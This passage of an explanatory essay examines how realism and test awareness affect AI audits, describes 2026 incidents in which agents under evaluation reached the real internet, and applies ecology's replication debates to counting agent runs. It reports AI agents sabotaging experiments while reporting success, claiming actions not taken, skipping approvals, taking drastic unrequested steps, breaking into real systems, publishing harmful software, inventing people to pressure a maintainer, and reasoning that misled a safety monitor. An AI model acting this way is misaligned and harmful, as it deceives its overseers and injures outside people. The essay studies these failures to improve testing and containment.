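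In the standard audits, much of GPT-5.5's score came from drastic, unrequested actions, such as emailing a regulator. It took them after it had found documented wrongdoing and been bluntly ordered to stand down, with no one else to turn to. The refined audits never combined these conditions, and GPT-5.5 raised its concerns through normal channels instead. It had also been the model most likely to carry out blunt harmful requests. The subtler requests that replaced them worked on Sonnet 4.6, and to some extent on Opus 4.8, but not on GPT-5.5.

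Sonnet 4.6 usually refused when the harm in an audit was explicit. It was more likely to go along when the harm was part of routine work for a believable colleague, often after noting the problem in its reasoning. Opus 4.8 claimed to have done things it had not done, and skipped approval steps during long tasks. Both Claude models gave up a correct assessment when a sympathetic user objected once.

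The refined audits therefore found faults that the standard ones had missed. But the rise in scores does not measure how much the models had been hiding, because the refined audits changed both the situation and how realistic it looked. Skelly's comparison of tadpoles in tanks and ponds had the same flaw.

Ahlqvist and colleagues, by contrast, report that measured sabotage fell to nearly zero when Gram, Google's system for auditing its Gemini agents, used more realistic environments and fewer nudges to misbehave. If awareness of being tested had been restraining the agents, realism alone should have increased sabotage. But reducing the nudges also removed part of the treatment, so the effect of realism can't be isolated. The result does suggest that sabotage rates in heavily prompted audits are a poor estimate of how often agents sabotage ordinary work, though they might still do it if a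 real situation supplied the nudges.

### Whether awareness changes behaviour

A low realism win rate does not prove that a model behaves differently in tests. Researchers measure the rate by telling a model that one of two transcripts is a test and asking which. During an audit, the model sees only its own conversation, has a task to do, and may never consider whether it is being tested. It may also be just as suspicious in deployment. Kissane and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 sometimes confidently labelled real conversations as tests, and that it was most suspicious of the harmful ones. If a strange request arouses the same suspicion in tests and in deployment, as Souly and colleagues argue, the test can still be a fair guide to how the model handles such requests in deployment.

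Kissane and colleagues also checked whether more realistic audits changed the target's behaviour. Although the realism win rate rose sevenfold, Sonnet 4.5 cheated on the impossible check about as often as before. The older Sonnet 3.7 cheated slightly more in the realistic audits, but the uncertainty was large. The researchers caution that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain whether it is in a test or in real use, and a win rate of 32.8% is far from making a test look certainly real.

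Comparing runs in which a model voices suspicion with runs in which it doesn't is no more conclusive. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, placed Gemini 3.1 Pro in a fictional AI laboratory that was about to run an experiment the model had objected to. In one run, it secretly replaced the experiment's key data with zeros and reported a successful run. It covertly sabotaged the work in 7 of the 12 runs in which it said it might be in a test (58%) and in 4 of the other 8 (50%). A different outcome in one of those 12 runs would have closed the gap or doubled it.

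Steering gives stronger evidence because it changes awareness directly. Researchers find the pattern of activations that accompanies recognising a test, then strengthen or weaken it while the model works, leaving the task unchanged. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (Abdelnabi and Salem, 2025) did this with several open reasoning models. The effect on compliance with harmful requests presented as real differed between models. Increasing awareness raised QwQ's compliance from 36% to 56%, as if it thought the harm was imaginary. Qwen3's compliance rose from 20% to 42% when its awareness was reduced, as if awareness had been keeping it cautious.

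Steering has changed the behaviour of Anthropic's models too. When the company suppressed patterns linked to fake or suspicious content in Sonnet 4.5, the model voiced less suspicion and misbehaved more, according to the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. The notes *Evaluation Awareness* report that suppressing awareness in the later Claude Mythos Preview made the model cooperate more with misuse but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation.

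These results show that the patterns affect behaviour, but they may overstate the effect of knowing about a test. A model could use the same pattern to recognise both tests and swindlers. Weakening that pattern would then also make the model more gullible with real users, which would fit the increase in cooperation with misuse. A tester who weakened it would then be measuring a more trusting model than the one the company plans to release.

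Other evidence suggests a smaller effect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and others in which reasoning models' statements that they were in a test had little effect on their behaviour. This is compatible with the steering results if, as Heidari and colleagues found, what models write has little to do with what they represent internally. The same paper also cites a finding by Nayan and others that the ability to recognise a test and the ability to act on that recognition vary independently, so a model that excels at spotting tests may not change its behaviour in them.

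A model's belief about the purpose of a test also matters. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* examined the reasoning of Qwen3-32B on risky requests. When the model thought someone was testing its ability to follow instructions, it complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often than when it thought someone was testing its limits. A single rate of evaluation awareness would combine these two beliefs, even though they are associated with opposite errors in a safety test.

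The best evidence suggests that awareness of being tested can make some models behave better or worse, but nobody yet knows how to use a realism win rate to correct a misbehaviour score. To estimate the effect for a particular agent, a tester could keep the seed and the sequence of events fixed, change only the details that reveal the test, and see whether the agent acts differently. Critique refinement does not do this, because it rewrites the events as well as those details.

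## When a test is connected to the real internet

Connecting an agent to the real internet avoids the mistakes of an improvised audit, because the pages, delays and people it encounters are all real. But the agent can also affect those people, so the test becomes less contained as it becomes more realistic. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, AISI and Anthropic each disclosed that agents under test had acted against real people or organisations.

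OpenAI was the first to disclose an incident, on 21 July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that several OpenAI models had broken out of a sealed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Soon afterwards, AISI and Anthropic reported on agents that did not have to break out because they already had internet access, on purpose in AISI's test and by mistake in Anthropic's.

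### Open access on purpose

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of seven models, which the institute carried out to compare an existing cyber range with a new one. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving the test machines, and within about an hour it had stopped every run. Staff then found that 10 of the runs included actions outside the scope of the test. There were 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

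In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code accepted into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer who had to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but acknowledged that several attempts nearly succeeded and that human vigilance, rather than any technical barrier, had stopped them.

Most of the 19 actions were part of one agent's sustained effort, so counting runs better shows how common the behaviour was. Mythos 5 went out of scope in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). The other five models never did in their 44 runs. Even these counts warrant some caution, because one agent left messages and accounts that later agents used.

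AISI had left the connection open partly so that agents could download the tools they needed, and partly to measure what a model could do at its best. A capable human attacker can use the whole internet, so an agent without access might look weaker than it is. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks for the same reason. It says both choices were common practice. It also says it had accepted the risk with earlier models but did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

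An agent can get tools without open internet access. Testers can put approved tools inside the sandbox or let the agent fetch files from a few named sites. Matching a human attacker's access is harder, because attackers also use the internet to find people to deceive. To measure an agent's ability to deceive people safely, AISI would have needed people who had agreed to take part.

Faults in the test contributed to the behaviour. Some prompts wrongly led agents to believe that they could not solve the task within the rules. But agents also went out of scope in some runs where they had the instructions they needed, so the misleading prompts can't be the whole explanation. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it was unclear whether models trained to behave well needed that instruction. AISI could not establish when the agents understood that their actions were real.

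Open access also reduced AISI's control over the experiment. The outcome depended on one maintainer's caution, and nobody can repeat the test with that maintainer still unaware of it.

AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default. It is adding detailed limits on what its cyber ranges can reach, which its other evaluations already had. It is also adding monitoring that can block an action during a run, and checks that agents can solve each task in the intended way.

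### Seven runs that should have been offline

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs, and it found three incidents. In August it found a fourth, among transcripts that the first search had missed. Anthropic's September 2026 assessment describes a search of about 481 million transcripts, which revealed nothing else as serious.

All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to break into a fictional organisation's computers and find a hidden piece of information. The security company Irregular built the environments. According to the prompts, the agents had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The prompts also didn't limit where an agent could look.

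| Model | Runs | What went wrong in the exercise | What the model did outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | The model accidentally made its target unreachable and could not end the task | Entered an outside organisation's system and read one person's data |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | The model could not find the information in the fictional company's system | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name, and copied and changed user records |
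| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Anthropic is unsure what solution the designers intended | Published harmful software, which 15 outside systems installed |
| Internal research model | 1 | The target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Broke into an unrelated company's system, then stopped |

In two of these exercises, the target had become unreachable before the agent looked elsewhere. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to quit eight times, but the quit command did not work. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run with a permitted way to quit, the model always quit within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

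In deployment, an agent can usually tell its user that a job is impossible. These exercises didn't give agents that option, so some of their behaviour was an artifact of the test enclosure, although it had real victims.

### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The models had been told they were offline, so they "arguably reasonably" mistook real systems for simulated ones.

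By September, Anthropic thought it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now blamed two faults in the models as well as the open connection. These were biased reasoning, or interpreting evidence selectively to justify their actions, and recklessness, or a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

To test for bias, Anthropic showed each tool result Mythos 5 had received to a fresh copy of the model, without any context. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, but during the run Mythos 5 had clearly said so for only 1%. For the research model, the figures were 66% and 31% over the period when it was trying to work out where it was.

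Part of that gap has causes other than bias. The copies had not seen the prompt that ruled out internet access, which would have made even a careful reader lean towards thinking that the systems were simulated. Anthropic had also put the question to the copies directly, whereas Mythos 5 often did not consider it.

Resampling gives better evidence because it keeps the context. Researchers return to a chosen point in a transcript, change one detail and let the model continue many times, while another model simulates the tool responses. Anthropic did this at the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the harmful software. Adding signs that the system was real raised the share of replays in which the model described it as real or possibly real from about 11% to 88%. The share in which the model acted outside the sandbox stayed at about 45%.

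Mythos 5 changed its behavior only when told outright that the machine was on the public internet. It then never continued by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. This supports the charge of recklessness, because the model avoided the target only when it knew the target was real, and not when that was merely likely.

Mythos 5 also tended to continue with what it was already doing. The model stopped in 90% of replays when a reminder of the task's limits was the latest message, but in 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. In a short test the instructions are always recent, so the test may overstate how well an agent will follow them ten hours into a job.

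The July report presented it as somewhat reassuring that the research model, the newest of the three it covered, stopped after recognising a real company. When Anthropic replayed the run from that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so its restraint in the original run was probably luck. A model with a small chance of stopping at each action may still stop eventually, but it may take many more actions first.

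Biased reasoning can also mislead the AI models that monitor other models. Anthropic gave the Mythos 5 transcript to a monitor designed to catch sabotage and unusually reckless actions. The monitor flagged about 50% of the actions when Anthropic removed the model's reasoning, but only about 1% when the reasoning was included, because the reasoning repeatedly described everything as simulated.

Tools for interpreting the model's internal activity gave hints of doubts it had not written down, but Anthropic calls these results inconclusive. The company was also assessing its own models, largely with AI graders. It has agreed to let METR investigate independently, for eight weeks at first, with access to transcripts and employees who may share confidential information. AISI also planned a METR review of its incident.

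### Signs of reality and signs of permission

When Anthropic interrupted the attack at various points and asked, Opus 4.7 identified its target as real 89% of the time. But 75% of the time it also claimed to be authorised, because the company had nearly the right name and was reachable from the exercise. When asked who had given permission, it always admitted that it had none.

Anthropic then resampled the attack with different additions to the transcript. The table shows how often Opus 4.7 acted against the real company.

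| Addition to the transcript | Only read pages or data | Did something more serious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 20.8% | 69% |
| A record showing that the business was years old | 50.0% | 16.7% | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 20.8% | 2.1% | 23% |
| A message from the operator forbidding access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

All these percentages are consistent with 48 replays per condition. If that was the number, the difference between 69% and 67% is one replay, while the notice prevented 22.

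The notice both refused permission and indicated that the system was in real use. The refusal probably made the difference, because the company record had also been a sign of reality and had hardly any effect. The rates apply only to a model already in the middle of an attack, so they don't show how often Opus 4.7 would begin one.

This result affects what a tester has to make realistic. More convincing company records would not have changed what Opus 4.7 did, but a notice forbidding access would have. A sandbox without such notices would overestimate how often the model trespasses on systems that have them, while a sandbox with a notice on every forbidden system would underestimate how often it trespasses on systems that have none.

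Other models respond to different details. When Anthropic replaced the real company's name in the research model's transcript with an invented one, the share of replays in which the model stopped fell from 5.5% to zero. When Anthropic inserted into the model's reasoning a statement that the company was real, the model always stopped. A tester therefore can't use one model to work out which features of deployment a sandbox needs for testing another.

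### Recreating the incidents in a simulation

Anthropic's audits before release had not revealed how serious these faults were. None of the audits had included a cybersecurity exercise with signs that it was simulated, signs that it was real, and no solution within its rules. Anthropic has since built one, using an automated auditor and a simulated internet.

Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These actions included faking an identity, deceiving a person, planting harmful software and breaking into an outsider's system. The newer models did much better than Mythos 5 but no better than some older ones. Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company in four runs, had a rate of only 22%. From the simulation, Anthropic would have identified Mythos 5 as a concern but would not have singled out Opus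 4.7.

In every harmful run, the model said that at least part of its environment was fake. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after saying that their environment was simulated. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the computers were real but assumed that the people it dealt with were bots or actors.

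Anthropic admits that these results are confounded, because a model in a simulation is right to believe that nothing is real. One model might correctly infer from the style of the messages from "people" that a language model wrote them, and conclude that nobody could be hurt. Another might use the possibility of a simulation as an excuse to finish the task. Both would act the same way in the test and give the same reason. On the real internet, the first model would probably stop when it saw that the people were real, but the second might continue, as Mythos 5 did.

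The 82% figure could therefore greatly overstate what Mythos 5 would do to real targets, or it could be about right. Anthropic also cautions that the auditor tries to draw out bad behaviour, which probably raises the rates, and that nobody knows how often agents in deployment meet an impossible task with unclear limits.

A more convincing simulation would fool more models, but a model that suspected its targets were simulated would still be right. It would be wrong only if a target were real, and containment rules out most real targets. A tester could partly solve this problem by placing real systems just outside the task's stated limits, with their owners' consent. A model that dismissed those systems as simulated would then be wrong, and any damage would fall on people who had accepted the risk.

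Anthropic is concerned even when a model correctly believes it is in a simulation, because models may not be able to reliably tell simulations from real systems. An agent that thinks anything is allowed in a simulation becomes dangerous when it mistakes a real system for a simulated one.

The models' rates also depended heavily on the scenario. In a set of simulated coding tasks, an agent could not finish without testing or crossing the boundary of its sandbox. Mythos 5.1 never tried to cross it, although it had caused severe harm in a third of the capture-the-flag runs. Mythos 5 tried in about 60% of runs. The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried in 70%, although its capture-the-flag rate had been 27%.

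Comparisons within one scenario are more reliable than the rates themselves. Anthropic also built a simplified version of the OpenAI incident, and none of the eight released Claude models it tested attacked the simulated Hugging Face. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to cheat on tasks attacked it in 38% of runs. All the models were tested in the same artificial surroundings, so the surroundings alone can't explain the difference. But the training may have made the model more likely to dismiss its surroundings as fake.

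### The retreat from live access

After the incidents, Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reports that the company also paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. It used the time to add live monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, sets out the rules under which the cyber evaluations resumed. The evaluations have no internet connection by default, and testers must verify this before each one begins. When an outside tester needs a connection for an unreleased model, Anthropic works with the tester to decide whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope. Testers must also confirm that the task has a solution.

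The rules also change the wording of prompts. Testers should write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because the instruction still applies if someone leaves a connection open by mistake. The claim that the model has no access would then be false, and would give it a reason to think that everything it reaches is simulated.

Explicit limits make a test safer but less like ordinary use, since users often don't say what an agent must leave alone. Such a test can show whether an agent obeys the limits it was given, but not whether it would respect limits that nobody had mentioned. The agents in AISI's test failed to respect unstated limits.

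In October, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, including those outside cybersecurity, after finding that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. Newsradio 95 WXTK's *Anthropic Halts Internet Access Amid AI Model Issues* (2026) reports that the models had targeted government websites and the company plans to publish reports on their behaviour more often.

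Claude's users can still send it to the live web, so the suspension widens the gap between Anthropic's tests and deployment. A fixed collection of saved pages can replace much of what an agent reads, but the pages don't react when the agent fills in a form, and nobody replies to the agent's messages. Testers can simulate the replies, but then a model that says the other party is fake is again correct.

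OpenAI has made a similar change to training. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, describes offline environments for training and evaluating its most advanced models. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI造了个“假互联网”，两个被隔离的AI竟靠CPU缓存暗中传话* (2026) explains that OpenAI saves and indexes real web pages, and that models can still practise searching, browsing and operating a computer. OpenAI uses this offline web in all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for its frontier models.

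According to a TechCrunch report cited in *OpenAI odstřihla trénink AI od internetu* (Kurfürst, 2026), people at AI laboratories had recently called separating AI training from the internet almost unworkable. OpenAI has shown that it can be done, but has not shown how well the resulting agents will cope with the live web, where sites change and people respond to what an agent does.

OpenAI does not rely on isolation alone either. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the company concluded isolated environments could not contain highly capable models by themselves. The measures OpenAI published in November automatically stop work if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

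Anthropic suspects that because so much of its models' training took place in simulations, they learned to assume they were in one whenever they were unsure. If so, training models entirely offline could strengthen that assumption, which caused a lot of damage in the Mythos 5 incident.

Developers can try to offset this by teaching agents to stop at a boundary whether or not they think it is real. Anthropic has built training tasks in which a legitimate obstacle makes success impossible, and it rewards the model only for accepting failure. It left early versions of these tasks out of the final training of Mythos 5 and now considers that omission a mistake. In a later experiment, a version of the model trained on more such tasks averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with about 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic measured both scores in simulated scenarios,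 so a model that doubted its surroundings were real would have been correct.

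## How many runs, and what counts as a replicate

In AISI's July 2026 tests, Claude Mythos 5 went out of scope in 9 of its 43 runs. Those runs may provide fewer than 43 independent pieces of evidence, which would limit what anyone can conclude from that figure. Ecologists have argued about how to count such evidence since the 1980s, because it is easier to take many measurements from one lake than to study many lakes.

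### Leaves at two depths

Hurlbert's *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments* (1984) uses bags of dead leaves to explain the problem. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether maple leaves rot at different rates under 1 metre and 10 metres of water. She sinks eight bags together at one spot where the lake is 1 metre deep and eight at one spot where it is 10 metres deep. After a month she measures how much the leaves have rotted, and a statistical test finds a clear difference.

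The difference between the two spots is real, but it may not be due to depth. One spot may have a muddy bottom and the other gravel. Two spots at the same depth might differ just as much, and she can't check because she used only one spot at each depth. To compare depths, she has to spread the bags out along each depth so that her data include the variation from place to place.

An experimental unit is the smallest thing that can receive a treatment independently of the others. Here the unit is the location, and Hurlbert regards the bags as measuring instruments. Eight bags at one location measure it precisely but amount to a single replicate of its depth. Pseudoreplication is the mistake of treating such measurements as separate experimental units. Hurlbert found it in 27% of 176 experimental studies published since 1960, and in 48% of those that used statistics to test for an effect.

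Hurlbert also insisted on mixing the treatments in space. If all the fertilised plots are at the north end of a field, anything else that affects the north end will look like an effect of the fertiliser. With only a few plots, random assignment can produce such an arrangement by chance, so he was willing to relax randomisation to avoid it.

### One lake for each treatment

Oksanen (2001), in *Logic of experiments in ecology*, objected that ecologists were shrinking their experiments to fit in more replicates, some so far that the experiments could no longer answer the original question. In one of his examples, both extra food and protection from predators increased the number of voles in enclosures in the short term. But rival theories about what limits vole populations can all explain a short-term increase. Extra food may raise numbers for a while even if predators set the long-term limit,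 and vice versa. More enclosures would have made the result more precise, but would not have helped ecologists choose between the theories.

Oksanen also argued that a prediction about all lakes of some kind must hold for any one of them. An ecologist can therefore test it on one treated and one untreated lake, chosen at random, if the predicted change is much larger than the lakes' ordinary variation. He expressed the remaining risk as

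p₀ = pₛ + pₗ − pₛpₗ

Here p₀ is the probability of seeing the difference if the treatment does nothing. It combines pₛ, the probability that sampling error and variation within each lake would produce the difference, with pₗ, the probability that some other local event would. Only pₛ can be estimated from measurements of the two lakes, so pₗ has to come from knowledge of lakes. If pₛ is 0.01 and pₗ is 0.3, p₀ is about 0.31. Taking more water samples would reduce pₛ but could not bring p₀ below 0.3.

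Hurlbert replied in *On misinterpretations of pseudoreplication and related matters* (2004) that pseudoreplication is an error of analysis, and that an experiment without replicates is not automatically pseudoreplicated. He had accepted in 1984 that one lake per treatment is sometimes the best or only option. The error is to present pₛ as if it were p₀. Two lakes always differ somehow, so with enough samples a test will almost certainly find a difference even if the treatment did nothing. Half the time, that difference will be in the predicted direction, whereas a valid test at the usual 5% threshold would wrongly support the prediction only 2.5% of the time.

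Oksanen's own formula supports Hurlbert on this point. They still disagreed about how often ecologists can safely assume that pₗ is small, and about how ecologists should spend their money. Oksanen favoured many unreplicated experiments in different regions, whose results researchers could later combine in a meta-analysis. Hurlbert doubted that combining noisy studies would produce a clear answer. He also thought the approach suited only treatments strong enough to overwhelm everything else, which are often not the ones ecologists need to understand.

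Hurlbert's worry about noise seems overstated. Ten pairs of lakes in ten regions are ten replicates for testing whether a treatment works in general, provided each team randomly chooses which lake to treat and all ten publish their results. His worry about strong treatments is harder to answer, because small changes can matter too.

Hurlbert also corrected his own claim that nobody can test a treatment without replicating it. A researcher can give each of eight plots a different amount of fertiliser, fit a line to the yields, and estimate chance variation from the scatter around the line. Someone testing how pressure affects an AI agent could likewise build eight scenarios, each with a different level of pressure, instead of four with none and four with a lot.

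### How many lakes would be enough

In *Replication and Treatment Strength in Whole-Lake Experiments* (1989), Stephen Carpenter, the critic of microcosms, calculated what proper replication would require. He simulated experiments that changed the amount of fish-eating fish in lakes and measured the effect on the algae's productivity. With five treated and five reference lakes, a tenfold change in the fish, and at least three to five years of treatment, more than 80% of the simulated experiments gave a statistically significant result.

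Few research teams can get ten similar lakes for five years. With only two or three lakes per treatment, or a milder change, they would have a high risk of missing a real effect. Carpenter (1990), in *Large-Scale Perturbations*, warned that too few replicates may be worse than none, because researchers who forget how weak their test is will conclude that the treatment does nothing. He preferred a series of experiments, each on a single pair of lakes, started in different years and in many places.

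A team with several lakes can also treat each one differently to compare rival explanations. Carpenter, Cole and colleagues increased the phosphorus entering East Long Lake about 60-fold, but could not detect an effect on the algae from that lake's data alone (*Evaluating Alternative Explanations in Ecosystem Experiments*, 1998). A curtain they had installed to divide the original lake had changed East Long's water supply, and the water had darkened. The change in the water's chemistry had also reduced the number of fish that ate the larger animals grazing on algae. Because phosphorus, water colour and grazers had all changed together, the data could not separate their effects. Data from a second lake that went through the same changes could not have separated them either.

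The team had also fertilised two other lakes. Both had clearer water than East Long Lake, but one had large grazers and the other had small ones. Comparing these two lakes showed the effect of grazing, and comparing them with East Long Lake showed the effect of dark water. A model with all three causes and their interactions fitted the data far better than one that predicted each week's algae from the week before. However, the three lakes may have differed in other ways, and comparing models can only find the best explanation among those somebody thought to include.

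Sometimes researchers can't choose the treatment. Carpenter's 1990 paper describes George Box and George Tiao's study of ozone in Los Angeles. A new freeway took traffic away from the city at about the time a law changed the make-up of petrol, and a later law required cleaner engines. Ozone dropped immediately after the first two changes. After the engine law, it declined gradually in summer but hardly at all in winter.

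The statistics showed that the declines were unlikely to be random, but not what had caused them. The seasonal pattern fits the engine law, whose effect the researchers expected to depend on sunlight. The freeway and the petrol law came at the same time, so their separate effects remain unknown. Nobody could have replicated the events in Los Angeles, so researchers who insisted on replicates would have learned nothing from them.

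The AI incidents of 2026 were events of this kind. A single incident can disprove a claim that agents never try to deceive outsiders during a test, but it can't show how often they do, and it is weak evidence about why.

### Runs, tasks, environments and models

Testers of AI agents face different constraints from ecologists. Another run may cost a few dollars, but a new environment can take months to build, as AISI's Zero Energy range did, so testers are tempted to repeat runs in the environments they have. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs on Zero Energy are like 12 bags of leaves at one spot. They are strong evidence about that network but weaker evidence about other networks, because every run had the same faulty router.

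Replicates at each level of a test support a different conclusion. More runs of one task show how consistently an agent performs it. More tasks show how the agent does across that kind of work, and more environments show whether the result depends on one simulated company. A claim about AI agents in general also needs several models, preferably from different developers, since models from the same developer tend to share much of their training.

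The experimental unit isn't always obvious. In *EvoWeb* (2026), a coding agent receives ten requests in a row to change the same web application. Both the code and the conversation carry over, so a mistake on the second request can spoil the work on the eighth. Each sequence therefore counts as at most one independent replicate, and counting each request separately would be pseudoreplication.

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, provide a way to calculate what repeated runs are worth. Suppose an agent attempts n tasks m times each. Some of the variation in its results comes from differences between tasks (σ_b²), and the rest from differences between runs of the same task (σ_w²). The variance of its average score is then

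σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nm)

More runs reduce only the second part. The correlation within a task, ρ, is the share of the total variation that comes from differences between tasks, or σ_b²/(σ_b² + σ_w²). If N = nm is the total number of runs, the formula can be rearranged to give an effective sample size, the number of fully independent runs that would give an equally precise average:

N/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 50 tasks, 10 runs of each and ρ = 0.6, the effective sample size is 500/(1 + 9 × 0.6) = 500/6.4, or about 78. Even unlimited runs on those 50 tasks could not raise it above 50/0.6, or about 83. The table shows the effective sample size for different ways of dividing 500 runs among tasks, again with ρ = 0.6.

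| Tasks | Runs of each task | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 500 |
| 100 | 5 | 147 |
| 50 | 10 | 78 |
| 10 | 50 | 16 |
| 4 | 125 | 7 |

A correlation of 0.6 is realistic. Mustahsan and colleagues measured correlations of 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks, and 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, which tests whether a model can combine facts from several documents. They ran each of the 26 questions in GAIA's hardest level 64 times with GPT-5 and found a correlation of 0.63. By the formula, those 1,664 runs give about as much information as 41 independent runs.

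For the older GPT-4o, the correlation was 0.30, so the same number of runs is equivalent to about 83 independent ones. Mustahsan and colleagues treat a high correlation as a sign of a reliable agent, which is reasonable, but it also makes each repetition less informative. If an agent always solves a task or always fails it, a second run on that task adds no information.

Their paper also includes a simpler formula for the margin of error, which counts every run as independent, the mistake Hurlbert described. In the example with 50 tasks, the formula would make the margin about 2.5 times too small for a conclusion about new tasks.

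Repeated runs of the same tasks count for less only when a tester wants to generalise beyond those tasks. A company that wants an agent to write the same 50 reports every week doesn't need to know about other reports, so every extra run improves its estimate. Repeated runs also show how much to trust a small difference between models. In *EvoWeb*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 scored 0.001 apart, while each model's score varied by about 0.025 from run to run.

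The largest recent study of repeated runs, *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026), released more than 18,000 runs in which agents had to find and operate specialist scientific models. About 54% of the variation in scores came from differences between runs of the same configuration, so comparing configurations on one run each could easily mislead. The information an agent received affected its score more than the size of its model or the time it had.

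But the study used only four tasks, from astrophysics and genomics. One rewards an agent for ignoring the specialist model, which is weaker than the agent, and another requires the agent to train the specialist further. Wiedmann and colleagues chose these contrasts deliberately, much as Carpenter's team used contrasting lakes. The runs show what mattered in these four tasks, but model size might matter most in a fifth.

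The choice of what to count as a replicate can change a conclusion. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a comparison of two configurations on five tasks with three runs each. Averaging the three runs gave one pair of results per task, or five pairs in total. The t statistic, which measures a difference against its uncertainty, was 2.41, below the 2.776 needed for significance. Counting each run separately would have given 15 pairs and lowered the threshold to about 2.145, which a value of 2.41 would have exceeded.

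An average score also doesn't show how consistently an agent completes each task. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) points out that two runs can have nearly the same total score while succeeding on different tasks, so it reports both the share of tasks an agent completed in at least one of three runs and the share it completed in all three. Suppose two agents each succeed 60% of the time. If the first always completes the same 60% of tasks, both shares are 60%. If the second has a 60% chance on every task, its shares are about 94% and 22%. An employer who can check the work and retry may be happy with the second agent, but one who needs the job done right every time will prefer the first.

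### Three successes in ten, and no failures in 150

A small number of runs leaves a lot of uncertainty about the success rate, even when the runs are fully independent. Claude Mythos Preview took over AISI's simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts, which gives an exact 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65% for its underlying success rate. If the true rate were 7%, there would be only about a 2.5% chance of three or more successes in ten attempts, and if it were 65%, there would be about the same chance of three or fewer.

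A newer version of the model succeeded in 6 of 10 runs, compared with 3 of 10 for the older version. If the versions were equally capable and the nine successes fell at random among the 20 runs, a split at least this uneven would occur about 37% of the time. The improvement may well be real, but these runs are weak evidence for it.

Large effects need fewer runs, as Oksanen argued about lakes. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts on Zero Energy, which gives an interval of about 74% to 100% for its success rate. Those 12 runs are enough to show that it can usually break into that network.

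Rare failures are hard to rule out without many runs. Suppose an agent does nothing harmful in 150 independent runs. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)¹⁵⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 2%. At the usual 95% level, the clean record is therefore compatible with a failure rate near 2%, or 20,000 failures in a million uses. After a clean record, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs, so a tester would need about 30,000 clean runs to rule out a rate above one in 10,000.

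If the 150 runs are 15 tasks with 10 runs each and ρ = 0.6, they provide about as much information as 23 independent runs, and the upper limit rises to about 12%. The tester would also have to assume a value for ρ, because a test with no failures gives no information about whether failures cluster. Running 150 different tasks once each would avoid most of this problem.

### Agents that find each other's work

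All these calculations assume that runs do not influence each other. In AISI's July 2026 tests, one agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to collaborate with other agents working on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing its accounts and materials, which later agents found and used, according to AISI.

Hurlbert described the same fault in aquariums. If all the tanks in one treatment share a water supply, a disease in one tank can spread to the rest, and a single accident then looks like an effect of the treatment. AISI ran its agents on separate virtual machines, but GitHub similarly connected them.

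If Mythos 5's 43 runs had been independent, 9 out-of-scope runs would imply a rate between about 10% and 36%. The real uncertainty is wider because some agents built on what others had left. What earlier agents left behind could also bias a comparison between models, since an agent that runs on the last day can find more discarded accounts than one that runs on the first, whichever model it uses.

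More runs don't solve this, because each run leaves more material for later agents to find. Testers can instead prevent agents from posting where others can read, or delete everything each agent leaves before the next one starts. Sealed sandboxes need these precautions too, because agents can read earlier attempts in a version history, as Anthropic's did. If testers can't separate the runs completely, they can mix the models in time, as Hurlbert mixed treatments in space, and record the order. They should then count each group of connected runs as one unit.

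### Websites that change between runs

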